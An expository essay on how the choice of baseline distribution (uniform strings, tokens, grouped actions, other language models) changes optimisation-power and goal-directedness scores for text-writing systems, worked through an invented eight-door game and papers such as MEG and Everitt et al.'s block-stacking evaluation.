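# Choosing a baseline distribution for measuring optimisation power when actions are free-form text

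## What does an optimisation-power measure compare an outcome with?

Optimisation power measures how far a system has pushed the world towards outcomes that rank high on some goal. To compute it, one works out how probable an outcome at least as good as the system's would have been if the actions had been drawn from a baseline probability distribution instead. The smaller this probability, the higher the score. The score is undefined until someone specifies the baseline. This is manageable in a board game, because the rules at least list the legal moves, but a system that acts by writing text has no such list, and nothing in the situation determines how probable each text would have been without the system.

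Scores are measured in bits, each representing a halving of the probability, so an outcome with a baseline probability of 1/8 scores 3 bits. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, use coin tosses to explain the same scale for the S-value, the negative base-2 logarithm of a P-value. The P-value is the probability of a test result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis and all the background assumptions hold. A 10-bit result is as surprising as ten heads in a row from a fair coin, which has a probability of about 0.001. Optimisation power uses the same formula, with "at least as good" in place of "at least as extreme". The main caution also carries over, which is that an S-value applies to one test under one set of assumptions, and different assumptions will usually give a different value.

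Most systems that act by writing text are language models, which respond to a prompt, the text supplied by a user or developer, by emitting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the standard mathematical definition of a language model as a probability distribution over complete strings, which are finite sequences of symbols. There are infinitely many strings, so the distribution can't be written out in full. Instead, as *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) explains, modern models supply the probability of a string as a product of the probability of the first token, that of the second given the first, and so on up to a special symbol that ends the string. If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the sequence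 has probability 1/64, or 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. Once the prompt and the method of picking tokens are fixed, the reply is a random string, which is how *Prϵϵmpt* (2025), a paper on sanitising sensitive prompts, treats it, and changing the prompt changes the distribution.

### From counting to a default distribution

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed the measure in a 2008 blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. It needs a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better, and a way to measure the space of outcomes, which can be a plain count if the space is finite. With a count, the score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of all outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post that reviews this definition and some rivals, gives the example of somebody who achieves the second-best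 of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good (the best one and the second-best itself), so the fraction is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. An outcome in the top millionth scores about 20 bits, and one in the top trillionth scores about 40. Yudkowsky illustrates still higher scores with the example of randomly reordering the letters in a book, which would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

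A count depends on how one draws up the list. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a list with a single outcome in which the laws of physics hold, followed by a huge number in which they break. Anything that prefers the first outcome then looks like a superb optimiser, even if it does nothing. Similarly, adding 1,016 impossible outcomes to the bottom of the list of eight raises the second-best outcome from 2 bits to 9, because 2/1,024 is 1/512. Another commenter, under the 2008 post, complained that the metric seemed to depend more on the size of the problem space than on anything else, which seems right for a plain count.

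The 2023 post therefore puts a default distribution, p, where the count was. It describes p as our beliefs about the outcome if we do not act, or if we take some default action. The definition becomes

OP(x) = −log₂ p(outcomes at least as good as x).

The quantity inside the logarithm is the tail probability, the chance of doing at least this well by default. A score of two bits now means that this chance was 1/4. Impossible outcomes have probability zero, so adding more of them doesn't change the sum. The definition also works for infinite sets of outcomes, where counting fails, and it reduces to the old count when p is uniform. Yudkowsky's post had already described the score as the improbability of an event in the absence of optimisation, relative to a prior measure of the unoptimised probabilities. The later version makes p an explicit input that somebody has to supply.

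### From actions to outcomes

The default distribution p covers outcomes. For a system that writes text it is more natural to start with a distribution over actions, since text is what the system controls. Write b(a) for the probability that the baseline takes action a, and P(x|a) for the probability that outcome x follows when something takes that action. Then

p(x) = Σₐ b(a) P(x|a).

Here p(x) is the total probability of all the ways that an action drawn from the baseline, followed by the world's response, can lead to x. The measure then sums p over every outcome at least as good as the one achieved and takes the logarithm as before.

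Yudkowsky's 2008 post also includes a baseline over actions. He considers somebody who knows what each plan would lead to and has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number rather than only a rank. This person could calculate how improbably high a plan's expected utility is, relative to a measure over all possible plans. Yudkowsky doesn't specify which measure to use.

Starting from actions changes the score, sometimes greatly. A commenter on the 2023 post described two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Counting possible worlds gives the first press an enormous score, although the two buttons are about equally hard to press. If the baseline is instead a random press, worlds that neither button leads to drop out of the calculation. The best world then has probability 1/2, so reaching it scores 1 bit, and the taco scores 0 because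 every press does at least as well.

A baseline that is uniform over actions is usually not uniform over outcomes. Suppose a room has eight doors and ten levers. Three of the levers open door 7, and each of the other seven opens a different one of the remaining doors. Pulling a lever at random opens door 7 with probability 3/10, so someone who wanted door 7 and got it scores log₂(10/3), or 1.74 bits. With a baseline uniform over the eight doors, they would score 3 bits. Both baselines are reasonable, so a description of a baseline as "uniform" is incomplete unless it says what the baseline is uniform over.

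### The eight-door game

An invented game that uses text instead of levers is small enough to score by hand. A system receives a prompt that describes eight doors, with an instruction to open door 7, and writes one reply. Each door has its own three-token command. The first command in the reply opens its door, and any later commands have no effect. A reply with no command opens nothing. The system succeeds if door 7 opens and fails otherwise. It succeeds in 90% of runs.

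The preference ordering here has only two ranks, success and failure. Let b, without brackets, stand for the baseline probability of success. If the system opens door 7, the outcomes at least as good are exactly the successes, so the score is log₂(1/b). If it fails, whether by opening door 3 or by writing a sonnet, every outcome is at least as good as the one it got, so the tail probability is 1 and the score is 0.

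The game is deterministic, so P(success|a) is either 0 or 1 for any given reply, and b is the total baseline probability of all replies whose first command opens door 7. Multiplying three token probabilities gives the chance that a reply begins with the command, but b must also include replies where the command comes after a greeting or two paragraphs of reasoning.

The score so far is for a single run. Expected optimisation power is the average score over the outcomes that a system actually produces. The 2023 post defines it for an action, as the average over the outcomes the action may lead to. For the system in the game, it is 0.9 × log₂(1/b). Scoring the baseline's own replies the same way would give an average of b × log₂(1/b). The table gives both averages for a few values of b.

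| Baseline probability of success, b | Score for opening door 7 | Expected score of the 90% system | Expected score of the baseline itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.9 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 1/8 | 3 bits | 2.7 bits | 0.375 bits |
| 1/1,024 | 10 bits | 9 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 1/1,048,576 | 20 bits | 18 bits | 0.00002 bits |

The system writes the same replies in every row. Its expected score goes from 0.9 bits to 18 because of b alone.

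### What a baseline scores against itself

Zero bits does not mean "no better than the baseline", as the last column of the table shows. The discrepancy is larger on finer scales of success.

Suppose that outcomes lie on a continuous scale with no ties, such as the profit from a negotiation, and draw one outcome from the baseline itself. With probability 1/2 it lands in the better half of the baseline's own outcomes, and then it scores at least 1 bit. With probability 1/4 it lands in the best quarter and scores at least 2. In general the chance of scoring at least s bits is 2⁻ˢ. The average of a quantity that is never negative equals the area under this curve, so the expected score is

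∫₀^∞ 2⁻ˢ ds = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits.

An outcome drawn at random from the baseline, with no optimisation, scores 1.44 bits on average. This average is the same whatever the baseline's shape, because the tail probability of a random draw is uniform between 0 and 1.

Greenland and Rafi (2020), in *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values*, give the same figure of 1.44 bits for a valid P-value when the tested model is true, and describe it as the expected "noise" in the score. Adding up the scores of a system that behaves exactly like its baseline on 100 independent tasks, each with a continuous scale, therefore gives about 144 bits. The statistician I. J. Good in effect subtracted the 1.44 bits from each score. Greenland and Rafi decline to do so because scores below 1.44 then turn negative, which makes no sense for an amount of information against a hypothesis. The case for subtracting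 looks better for optimisation, where a negative number could mean "did worse than the baseline on average", which the uncorrected score cannot express. For example, a system that always lands exactly on the baseline's median outcome has an uncorrected score of 1 bit, which looks like an achievement but is less than the baseline itself scores on average.

Ties make the offset smaller. With eight equally likely outcomes, all ranked differently, the average self-score is 1.09 bits. In the eight-door game, which has only two ranks, the average self-score is at most 0.53 bits, reached when b is about 0.37. The offset hardly matters when b is small, but expected scores from a pass-or-fail task are still not directly comparable with those from a finely graded one, because the two scales start at different places.

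A related quantity does start at zero. The KL divergence, named after Kullback and Leibler, is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that a system and a baseline give to what the system produces. If q(a) is the probability that the system takes action a, then

KL(q‖b) = Σₐ q(a) log₂[q(a)/b(a)].

KL divergence measures how differently a system behaves from the baseline, without using a preference ordering. It is zero when the two are identical, and infinite if the system ever does something to which the baseline gives zero probability. Suppose the baseline opens each of the eight doors with probability 1/8. A system that always opens door 3 and a system that always opens door 7 then both have a KL divergence of 3 bits over doors. If the goal is to open door 7, the first system has zero optimisation power and the second has 3 bits, because optimisation power measures how much better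 a system does on the stated goal. One can also compute the divergence over whole replies, where it is at least as large as it is over doors, because two writers who open the same doors may still word their replies differently.

### Where the default comes from

The most direct objection to this appears in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. One commenter granted that a non-uniform default distribution would fix some of the oddities of counting. A taco is less likely to turn up in the desert than in Berkeley, so getting one in the desert should score more. But it is unclear how anyone would know that it is less likely, or by how much. The commenter wrote that constructing the right default distribution seems to be "the entire problem" of saying what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what the measure was meant to establish. On this view, the formula takes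 a task's difficulty as an input and only converts it to a logarithmic scale.

This is nearly literally true for the eight-door game, where everything in the score beyond the success rate comes from b. The measure can still be useful despite the objection, because b is a definite number once somebody has specified a baseline, and two people who use the same baseline will agree on the score. But readers learn almost nothing from a figure such as "9 bits" if it is reported without its baseline.

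Garrett Baker raised a different worry in the same comments. If the score measures how improbable an outcome was, then learning more about how a system works should make its outputs look less optimised. A programmer who writes an optimisation algorithm, and so knows what result it will reach, would have to say that it does not optimise. Another commenter replied that this misreads the measure, which is how surprising the outcome would be if no optimiser were present. Someone who knows that an optimiser is at work will not be surprised, but that does not affect the score.

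Baker still objected that nothing would ever be an optimiser to an observer who knew everything. A further reply defended the post's formulas with the example of a room-tidying robot. Suppose an observer thinks a messy room has only a 1/2,048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot. If the robot goes in and the room ends up tidy, the score is 11 bits. All of those bits come from the observer's beliefs about the room without the robot, so the score rises as the observer grows more certain that the room would have stayed messy. Uncertainty about the robot adds nothing to the score, and the observer may even know its whole program.

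This answers the objection as Baker first put it, because the baseline stays fixed while knowledge of the system grows. The score still depends on the observer, though, since observers with different beliefs about the empty room will get different scores. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives an example of the same dependence. Yudkowsky noted that a solution a human finds obvious seems probable to that human and so counts for little, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard. The human is tacitly using a baseline that assumes a certain level of intelligence, and the same solution would look astonishing if the baseline were a random noise generator. He thought this was one reason people said AI had made no progress.

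A high score does not establish that an optimiser was at work. A commenter on the 2008 post gave the example of knowing in advance that any optimiser would have achieved at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimiser, even though the baseline would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. Inferring an optimiser also requires the probability of the outcome with an optimiser present, which the tail probability does not include. *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) similarly interprets S-values only as the degree to which data depart from what the analyst's assumed model predicts. Whether the departure makes the model unacceptable depends on the context and the analyst's purposes.

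The defence of the robot example ended with a suggestion for readers who distrust claims about what might have happened, which was to treat the measurement as a controlled experiment. The experimenter sets up the messy room and records what happens with the robot in it, then sets the room up the same way and records what happens without the robot. Language models suit such experiments unusually well. An experimenter can present the same prompt thousands of times, and if the baseline is itself a language model, anyone with access to it can compute its probabilities, so they are no longer just an observer's private beliefs.

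But in the eight-door game, "without the robot" would mean that nobody writes a reply, so no door opens and b is 0. Any success, by any system, would then score infinitely many bits. The experiment gives a usable number only if we replace the system with another source of text, such as a random string generator, another language model or the same model under a different prompt. The instruction to remove the optimiser leaves that choice open.

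## What does a uniform baseline over text mean?

A random string generator gives every string the same probability, so it uses no knowledge of language or doors. This makes it seem like the most neutral replacement for the system in the eight-door game, but someone must still choose how long the strings may be and what counts as one symbol. These choices can change the score by tens of bits.

### The length cap

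There is no uniform distribution over all finite strings, because there are infinitely many. If they all had the same positive probability, the total would exceed 1, and if they all had probability zero, the total would be zero. A uniform baseline therefore needs a maximum string length, so that it can give every string in a stated finite set the same probability.

Nearly all of the baseline's replies then have the maximum length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 times as many strings of 200 tokens as of 199. If the maximum is 200 tokens, 99.999% of the probability falls on replies of exactly 200 tokens, and most of the rest on replies of 199. The short answers that people and language models often give have almost no probability.

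Suppose replies in the door game are three tokens long. The only successful reply is the door 7 command, so b, the baseline probability of success, is 1/100,000³ = 10⁻¹⁵, and opening door 7 scores 49.8 bits. If replies run to 200 tokens, the command can start at any of 198 positions, so b is about 198 times larger and the score falls to 42.2 bits. (The chance that another door's command comes first is too small to matter.) A cap of 1,000 tokens gives 39.9 bits. With a cap of a quadrillion tokens, a random reply would almost certainly contain some command, and the first one would be equally likely to be any of the eight, so the score would be 3 bits.

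A longer cap has the opposite effect if the game accepts only a command with nothing around it. Nearly all of the baseline's 200-token replies then fail because they are too long. The one successful string has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so it scores 3,322 bits.

One can avoid the cap by drawing one token at a time, with an end-of-reply marker as one more equally likely option. This defines a distribution over all finite strings, but not a uniform one, because each additional token makes a string about 100,000 times less likely. Replies drawn this way average 100,000 tokens, and opening door 7 scores 33.2 bits if the command can appear anywhere in the reply.

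### Characters, tokens and alternative spellings

The choice of symbol matters as much as the length. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) uses several language models to measure how predictable English is. One of the models has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, which average 4.79 characters each on ordinary web pages. The text they measured used an alphabet of 93 characters, including capitals, digits, punctuation and the space.

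With these figures, a uniform baseline over tokens assigns 16.6 bits to each token, or about 3.5 bits per character of web text. A uniform baseline over the 93 characters assigns 6.5 bits to each character. A particular 1,000-character web passage therefore gets about 3,500 bits under the token baseline and 6,500 under the character baseline.

The token baseline makes ordinary English more probable because its vocabulary contains information about English. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains that the usual method of building a vocabulary starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair in a body of text. Common words and word endings therefore become tokens, while rare letter combinations mostly do not. A generator that picks tokens at random will produce nonsense, but much of it will be made of English words.

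If the door 7 command is 14 characters long, a uniform baseline over 14-character replies gives it 91.5 bits. The doors can also score differently, even though all eight commands have three tokens. If the command for door 3 is two characters longer than the one for door 7, it will appear 93² = 8,649 times less often in long replies made of random characters, so opening door 3 on request would score 13 bits more.

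Different token sequences can also produce the same text. A tokeniser, the program that converts text to tokens, always divides a given text the same way, but the pieces "do" and "or" also spell "door", as do four single letters. *Broken Tokens?* notes that the number of alternatives generally grows exponentially with the length of the text. If the door game's software reads characters, every token sequence that spells the command will open the door. There are 78 ways to cut 14 characters into three pieces. If the vocabulary contains all the pieces for ten of them, ten three-token replies succeed instead of one, and the score drops by 3.3 bits.

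This matters much less for a trained language model than for a uniform baseline, which gives equal weight to every token sequence of the same length. A trained model has learned from standard tokenisations and rarely produces others. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) reports evidence that the standard tokenisation is the most likely one, and that its probability is very close to the text's total probability across all tokenisations. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) estimates that counting only the standard tokenisation changes the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, though by more in texts with long, complex words.

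### Indifference and Bertrand's paradox

The usual argument for a uniform distribution is the principle of indifference, which says to give all possibilities the same probability if nothing favours one over another. But there are often several ways to list the possibilities. For example, we can list the outcomes of a die roll as "six" and "not six", but few people would give each a probability of 1/2.

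In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks a random radius and then a random point on it as the chord's midpoint, and 1/4 if one picks a random point inside the circle as the midpoint. Each procedure is uniform over its own set of possibilities. Somebody who wanted a chord longer than the side and got one would have an optimisation power of 1.58, 1 or 2 bits, depending on the procedure.

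The random-chord problem has a definite answer once someone specifies how to draw the chord. Similarly, "a random string" is at least as ambiguous as "a random chord" until someone specifies how to generate it. This difficulty arises even with finite sets, such as the 200-token replies and the 14-character replies.

Indifference is more convincing when the possibilities are symmetric. Swapping the labels of doors 3 and 7 throughout the game would change nothing else about it, which is a good reason to treat the doors alike. Tokens lack this symmetry because a very common word and a fragment of a rare surname play different roles in a language, and that difference is evidence against giving them equal probabilities.

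### How many of the bits come from writing English

A uniform baseline over strings mostly produces gibberish, so any system that writes readable text will get a high score for that alone. We can estimate that part of the score from the entropy of English, which is the average information per symbol given the preceding text.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next character of a text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) gives his estimate as about 1 bit per letter, compared with 4.8 bits per letter for a random string over 26 letters and a space. On this estimate, printed English is about 80% redundant.

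Zhong and colleagues also made the measurement with a language model, Llama-3.3-70B. They recorded the probability it gave to each successive token in 925 stories that people had posted on Reddit. On average, each token carried 2.56 nats of information, or about 3.7 bits. A uniform baseline over 100,000 tokens assigns 16.6 bits to each token. The other 12.9 bits reflect only that the text is an English story and not noise. This split is approximate, partly because the number of bits per token depends on the tokeniser. The model's average is also an upper bound on the true entropy, so the share that comes from readability may be larger still.

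The uniform baseline assigns 3,322 bits of optimisation power to a 200-token story. About 739 of these bits distinguish the story from others that people might write. The remaining 2,583, or 78%, distinguish stories from random tokens.

A uniform baseline hides most of what one would want to know about a writer. Suppose the goal is a good story and no gibberish counts as one. A system whose story barely ranks in the better half of human stories scores about 2,584 bits, and one whose story barely ranks in the best thousandth scores about 2,593. The difference in quality adds only 9 bits, about a third of 1% of either score, whereas asking for stories one token longer would add 12.9 bits to both.

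Yudkowsky's baseline in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a random reordering of a book's letters, has a milder form of the same problem. It preserves the frequency of every letter, but a play as good as Shakespeare's would still get much of its score for consisting of words and sentences.

The entropy of English has no single value, so subtracting a fixed number of bits per token would not solve the problem. Scheibner and colleagues found that web text keeps getting more predictable as a model sees more of it, out to about 10,000 characters. Poems were harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia articles, and their predictability seemed to plateau. Zhong and colleagues found lower entropy in children's stories than in general fiction, and higher entropy in poetry. Subtracting the right amount for a given text would require a model of that kind of text, and the corrected score would then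 be measured against that model rather than the uniform baseline.

### Grouping strings by effect

Another remedy is to sort strings into classes and spread the probability evenly over the classes. If two replies have the same effect, the difference in wording shouldn't matter. In the door game, every reply whose first command is for door 7 becomes one action, whether it is 3 tokens long or 200. With eight commands there are eight actions, so b is 1/8 and opening door 7 scores 3 bits.

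This removes the dependence on length, symbols and spelling. It also removes the bits awarded for writing English, because every draw from the baseline is now a valid command. But it leaves out replies that contain no command, which are almost all possible strings. Counting them as a ninth action gives a score of log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. Counting refusals and changes of subject separately gives ten actions and 3.32 bits. Distinguishing only "opens door 7" from "does anything else" gives two actions and 1 bit.

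In general the score is log₂(G/g), where G is the number of groups and g is the number that succeed. The score rises if we divide the failures more finely and falls if we divide the successes more finely. The doors are interchangeable, which is a good reason to give them equal probability. But this doesn't determine how much probability "no command" should get, because writing text with no command, such as a sonnet, is not interchangeable with opening a door.

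The table gives the results for the door game under the baselines so far.

| Uniform over | Baseline probability of success, b | Score for opening door 7 | Expected score of the 90% system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies of 14 characters | 2.8 × 10⁻²⁸ | 91.5 bits | 82.4 bits |
| Replies of 3 tokens | 10⁻¹⁵ | 49.8 bits | 44.8 bits |
| Replies of up to 200 tokens | 2.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 42.2 bits | 38.0 bits |
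| Each next token, including an end marker | 10⁻¹⁰ | 33.2 bits | 29.9 bits |
| Eight commands and "no command" | 1/9 | 3.17 bits | 2.85 bits |
| Eight commands | 1/8 | 3 bits | 2.7 bits |
| "Door 7" and "anything else" | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.9 bits |

### Who chooses the groups?

Sometimes the software determines which replies count as the same action. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025), language models stacked blocks in a simulated world. A model could write any reasoning, but the simulation acted only on a short instruction in angle brackets, such as to measure block a or stack a on b. The program that reads the brackets therefore sorts an enormous number of possible replies into a short list of actions.

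A list of this kind is useful because it exists before anyone sees the results, and two evaluators who use it will get the same groups. But its length may only reflect what the programmer found convenient. If the door game also had a command to look at each door, there would be 16 commands and opening door 7 would score 4 bits, although opening it would be no harder. Many real interfaces also include commands that contain free text. A command to send an email is one item on the list, but the email can say anything, so evaluators still have to choose a baseline for its text.

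Ordinary conversation has no such program, so we would have to group replies by meaning. Researchers who work on semantic entropy, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about an answer, do this automatically. They sample several answers to the same question and put two answers in the same cluster if a language model judges that each implies the other. They then compute the entropy over clusters instead of strings, so a model that gives the same answer in ten wordings counts as certain.

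Such clusters could serve as grouped actions, but they depend on how the answers were sampled and which model judges the implications. The clusters cover only the sampled answers, so a different sampler or a larger sample may produce more of them. The model's judgments determine where one meaning ends and the next begins. Strings with the same meaning can also have different effects. "Kindly open the seventh door" may mean the same as the door 7 command, but the game's software does not recognise it, so it opens nothing. There is also no limit to the number of different things one can say, so a uniform distribution over all meanings has the same problem as one over all strings.

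### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a more developed measure with a uniform baseline, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The paper builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system if doing so helps to predict what the system does. MEG measures how much attributing the goal improves prediction, compared with guessing uniformly among the available options.

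The calculation begins with a utility function. For every average utility that some policy could reach, one finds the most random policy that reaches it. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each option in each situation.) This yields a family of model agents, from very poor to perfect, which are random in every respect except how well they do on the goal. One then picks the member of the family that best predicts the real system and measures its advantage over a uniform guess:

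MEG(π) = maxₘ E_π[ Σ_D ( log m(D | what the system observes) − log(1/|D|) ) ].

Here π is the system's policy, m ranges over the family of model agents, D ranges over the decisions, and |D| is the number of options at decision D. E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

In their example, a mouse has some cheese to its left or its right. It sees where the cheese is and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The model agent that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and the average log-probability of its predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess between the two options gets ln(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets the maximum score of 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

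In the standard kind of decision problem in the MEG paper, the best predictor always has the same average utility as the system. MEG is therefore the KL divergence from the uniform baseline to the most random policy with that average utility. For the door game with eight grouped actions, that policy opens door 7 with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 1/70. Its divergence from uniform is 2.25 bits, a little less than the expected optimisation power of 2.7 bits.

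MEG and optimisation power give different numbers for two reasons. First, a system that opens doors at random has an MEG of zero but an expected optimisation power of 0.375 bits. Second, MEG is positive for reliable failure as well as reliable success. A system that avoids door 7 and opens the other seven equally often has an MEG of 0.19 bits, although its optimisation power is zero. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because reliably bad results are also unlikely to be an accident, and they note that one could add a minus sign to scores for doing worse than random.

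The highest possible MEG is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision. For a reply of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, this is 200 × log₂ 100,000, or about 3,300 bits. Only a system that follows the unique best policy (or the unique worst) reaches it. The MEG of the 90% system in the door game is far lower, because many 200-token replies open door 7. It is about 37.5 bits if only opening door 7 has value.

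MEG can also be used when the goal is unknown, by taking the highest score across all utility functions over the variables that the goal might involve. If these variables include the system's own output, the result is useless. A program that always prints the same 200-token sonnet perfectly optimises the utility function "print exactly this sonnet", so it gets the full 3,300 bits. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy has maximal goal-directedness towards its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough, and warn that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful. The goal has to concern something beyond the text, such as which door opens.

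In a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal square without stepping off a cliff, MEG for the stated goal was 37.8 with one goal square, 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, although it rose slightly to 18.9 with four. When more policies do well at a task, doing well is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at it. Optimisation power also falls as the target grows, because a larger target has a larger tail probability.

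### Do the counterexamples to MEG work?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they give several variations on the mouse example. In the first, there is no cheese, so every way of moving is equally good. They say random wandering is then indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and conclude that, on the definition as it stands, "any agent is goal-directed toward anything outside of its influence".

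The formula instead gives an MEG of zero when there is no cheese, however the mouse moves. Every policy then has the same average utility, and the most random policy with that utility is the uniform one, so the family of model agents contains only the uniform policy. Its advantage over a uniform guess is zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero for any utility that a system's decisions cannot affect.

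Rajcic and Søgaard grant in a footnote that MEG is zero here. They object that zero is then also the highest possible value, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true but only a weak objection to MEG, because all behaviours equally show no sign of the goal, which seems right when none of them could affect whether it is achieved.

In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. MEG is zero again, because all policies have the same average utility. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt whether the proposition covers this case, since one could draw the causal diagram with an arrow from the mouse's choice to the result. But the proof depends on the policies having equal average utility, which they do with or without the arrow.

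The criticism has more force when the goal or the list of options is open to dispute. If the utility function is unknown and may depend on which side the mouse takes into the black hole, a mouse that always goes left gets 0.69 nats for "wanting" to be on the left. In their example of a stone in place of the mouse, MEG is zero if the stone's only option in the model is to stay put. But a careless modeller might list left, right and stay as options, and assign a utility of −1 to everything except reaching the cheese. The stone always stays. The model agent that predicts it best avoids the cheese and chooses equally between staying and moving away, so it gives "stay" a probability of 1/2, against 1/3 for the uniform guess. The stone therefore gets ln(3/2) = 0.41 nats for avoiding cheese, entirely because the model includes two options that the stone never had. A uniform baseline over text can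 similarly include strings that a system cannot produce.

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how to tell one goal from a slightly more specific one, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin. MacDermott and colleagues had acknowledged a version of this problem, writing that MEG depends heavily on which variables one measures and may change if one uses a variable with many values instead of two. They therefore treat MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a system, and say that a low score may just mean someone measured the wrong things. The two papers are closer on this point than the counterexamples suggest, because neither offers a way to choose the variables, or the options over which the baseline is uniform, from the mathematics alone.

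### Uniform over whole policies

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) uses a uniform distribution over whole policies. One version of its measure is a ratio of two probabilities. The numerator is the probability of getting a policy by choosing a random reward function and solving for a near-optimal policy, and the denominator is the probability of getting the same policy by picking one at random. The paper's small test problems have ten states and four actions, so there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, policies that assign a fixed action to each state. The probability of picking any given one of these at random is 2⁻²⁰, which is equivalent to 20 bits.

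Every policy has the same probability under the uniform distribution, so which of two policies scores higher in the same problem depends only on the other part of the ratio. Optimisation power differs because the tail probability depends on how many policies do at least as well.

A complete policy for a language model would specify a reply to every possible prompt, and the number of policies would be astronomically large. When Xu and Rivera turned to language models, they dropped the uniform baseline rather than try to sample from this set. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on maths problems with two kinds of training signal, one based on every token and one on only a few, and trained a classifier to distinguish the resulting models by their internal activations.

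### A random baseline for language models in practice

Everitt and colleagues did use a random baseline with language models. They object that measures such as MEG confuse goal-directedness with ability, since a weak system that tries hard may score below a strong one that doesn't. Their own definition compares a system's performance with what its abilities would allow:

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀]).

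R is the system's return, or total reward on the task. R₀ is the return of a baseline that acts uniformly at random, and R* is the return the system would get if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 0 means the system did no better than random, and 1 means it made full use of its abilities. Because the score is a ratio of returns rather than a number of bits, the baseline only has to supply an average return, not a tail probability.

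R* was estimated by breaking each task into smaller ones. In the simplest task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. In a separate test, the same model only had to estimate the height of one block, and its error was recorded. A simulation then added errors of this size to the true heights and picked the two blocks that looked tallest. The other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build such towers despite distractions and random disturbances, and to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

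The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all of them since superseded. Each model did each task with 3, 4 and 5 blocks, using 30 random seeds per block count. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short on the tasks that required measuring. All the models took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Ranked by how fully they used their abilities, the models came in roughly the same order across tasks, and this order differed from their ranking by performance. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did better but still fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

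The definition describes the baseline as choosing actions uniformly at random, but the simulation randomly draws a finished result rather than a string or individual moves. For the two-block tower, it picks two blocks. For the other tasks, it picks one of the possible arrangements of all the blocks. The baseline is therefore uniform over groups of actions, with one group for each tower or arrangement that a model might end up with.

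Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm tall, and is capable of finding the tallest pair, 18 cm, every time. Picking two blocks at random gives an average height of 16 cm. If the model's towers average 17 cm, its goal-directedness is (17 − 16)/(18 − 16) = 0.5. If the baseline were random strings instead, almost none would be valid instructions, so the average height would be practically zero. The same model would then score 17/18, or 0.94, and a model that stacked blocks at random would score 0.89 rather than 0.

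## What is measured when the baseline is another language model?

Random strings make a poor baseline because almost none of them are readable. Another language model avoids this problem if we give it the same prompt as the system and use the distribution of its replies as the baseline. With this policy baseline, the score depends on how often the other model would do as well. If it opens door 7 in 2% of its replies, b is 0.02 and opening the door scores log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits. The expected score of the 90% system is 5.1 bits, compared with 38 bits when the baseline was random replies of up to 200 tokens. The 33-bit difference came from things the other model can also do, such as writing words instead of noise.

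### Pretrained models, smaller models and people

Developers usually pretrain a chat model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. They then train it further, often with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes replies more likely if they earn a high reward. The model before this further training is an obvious baseline for measuring what the further training did.

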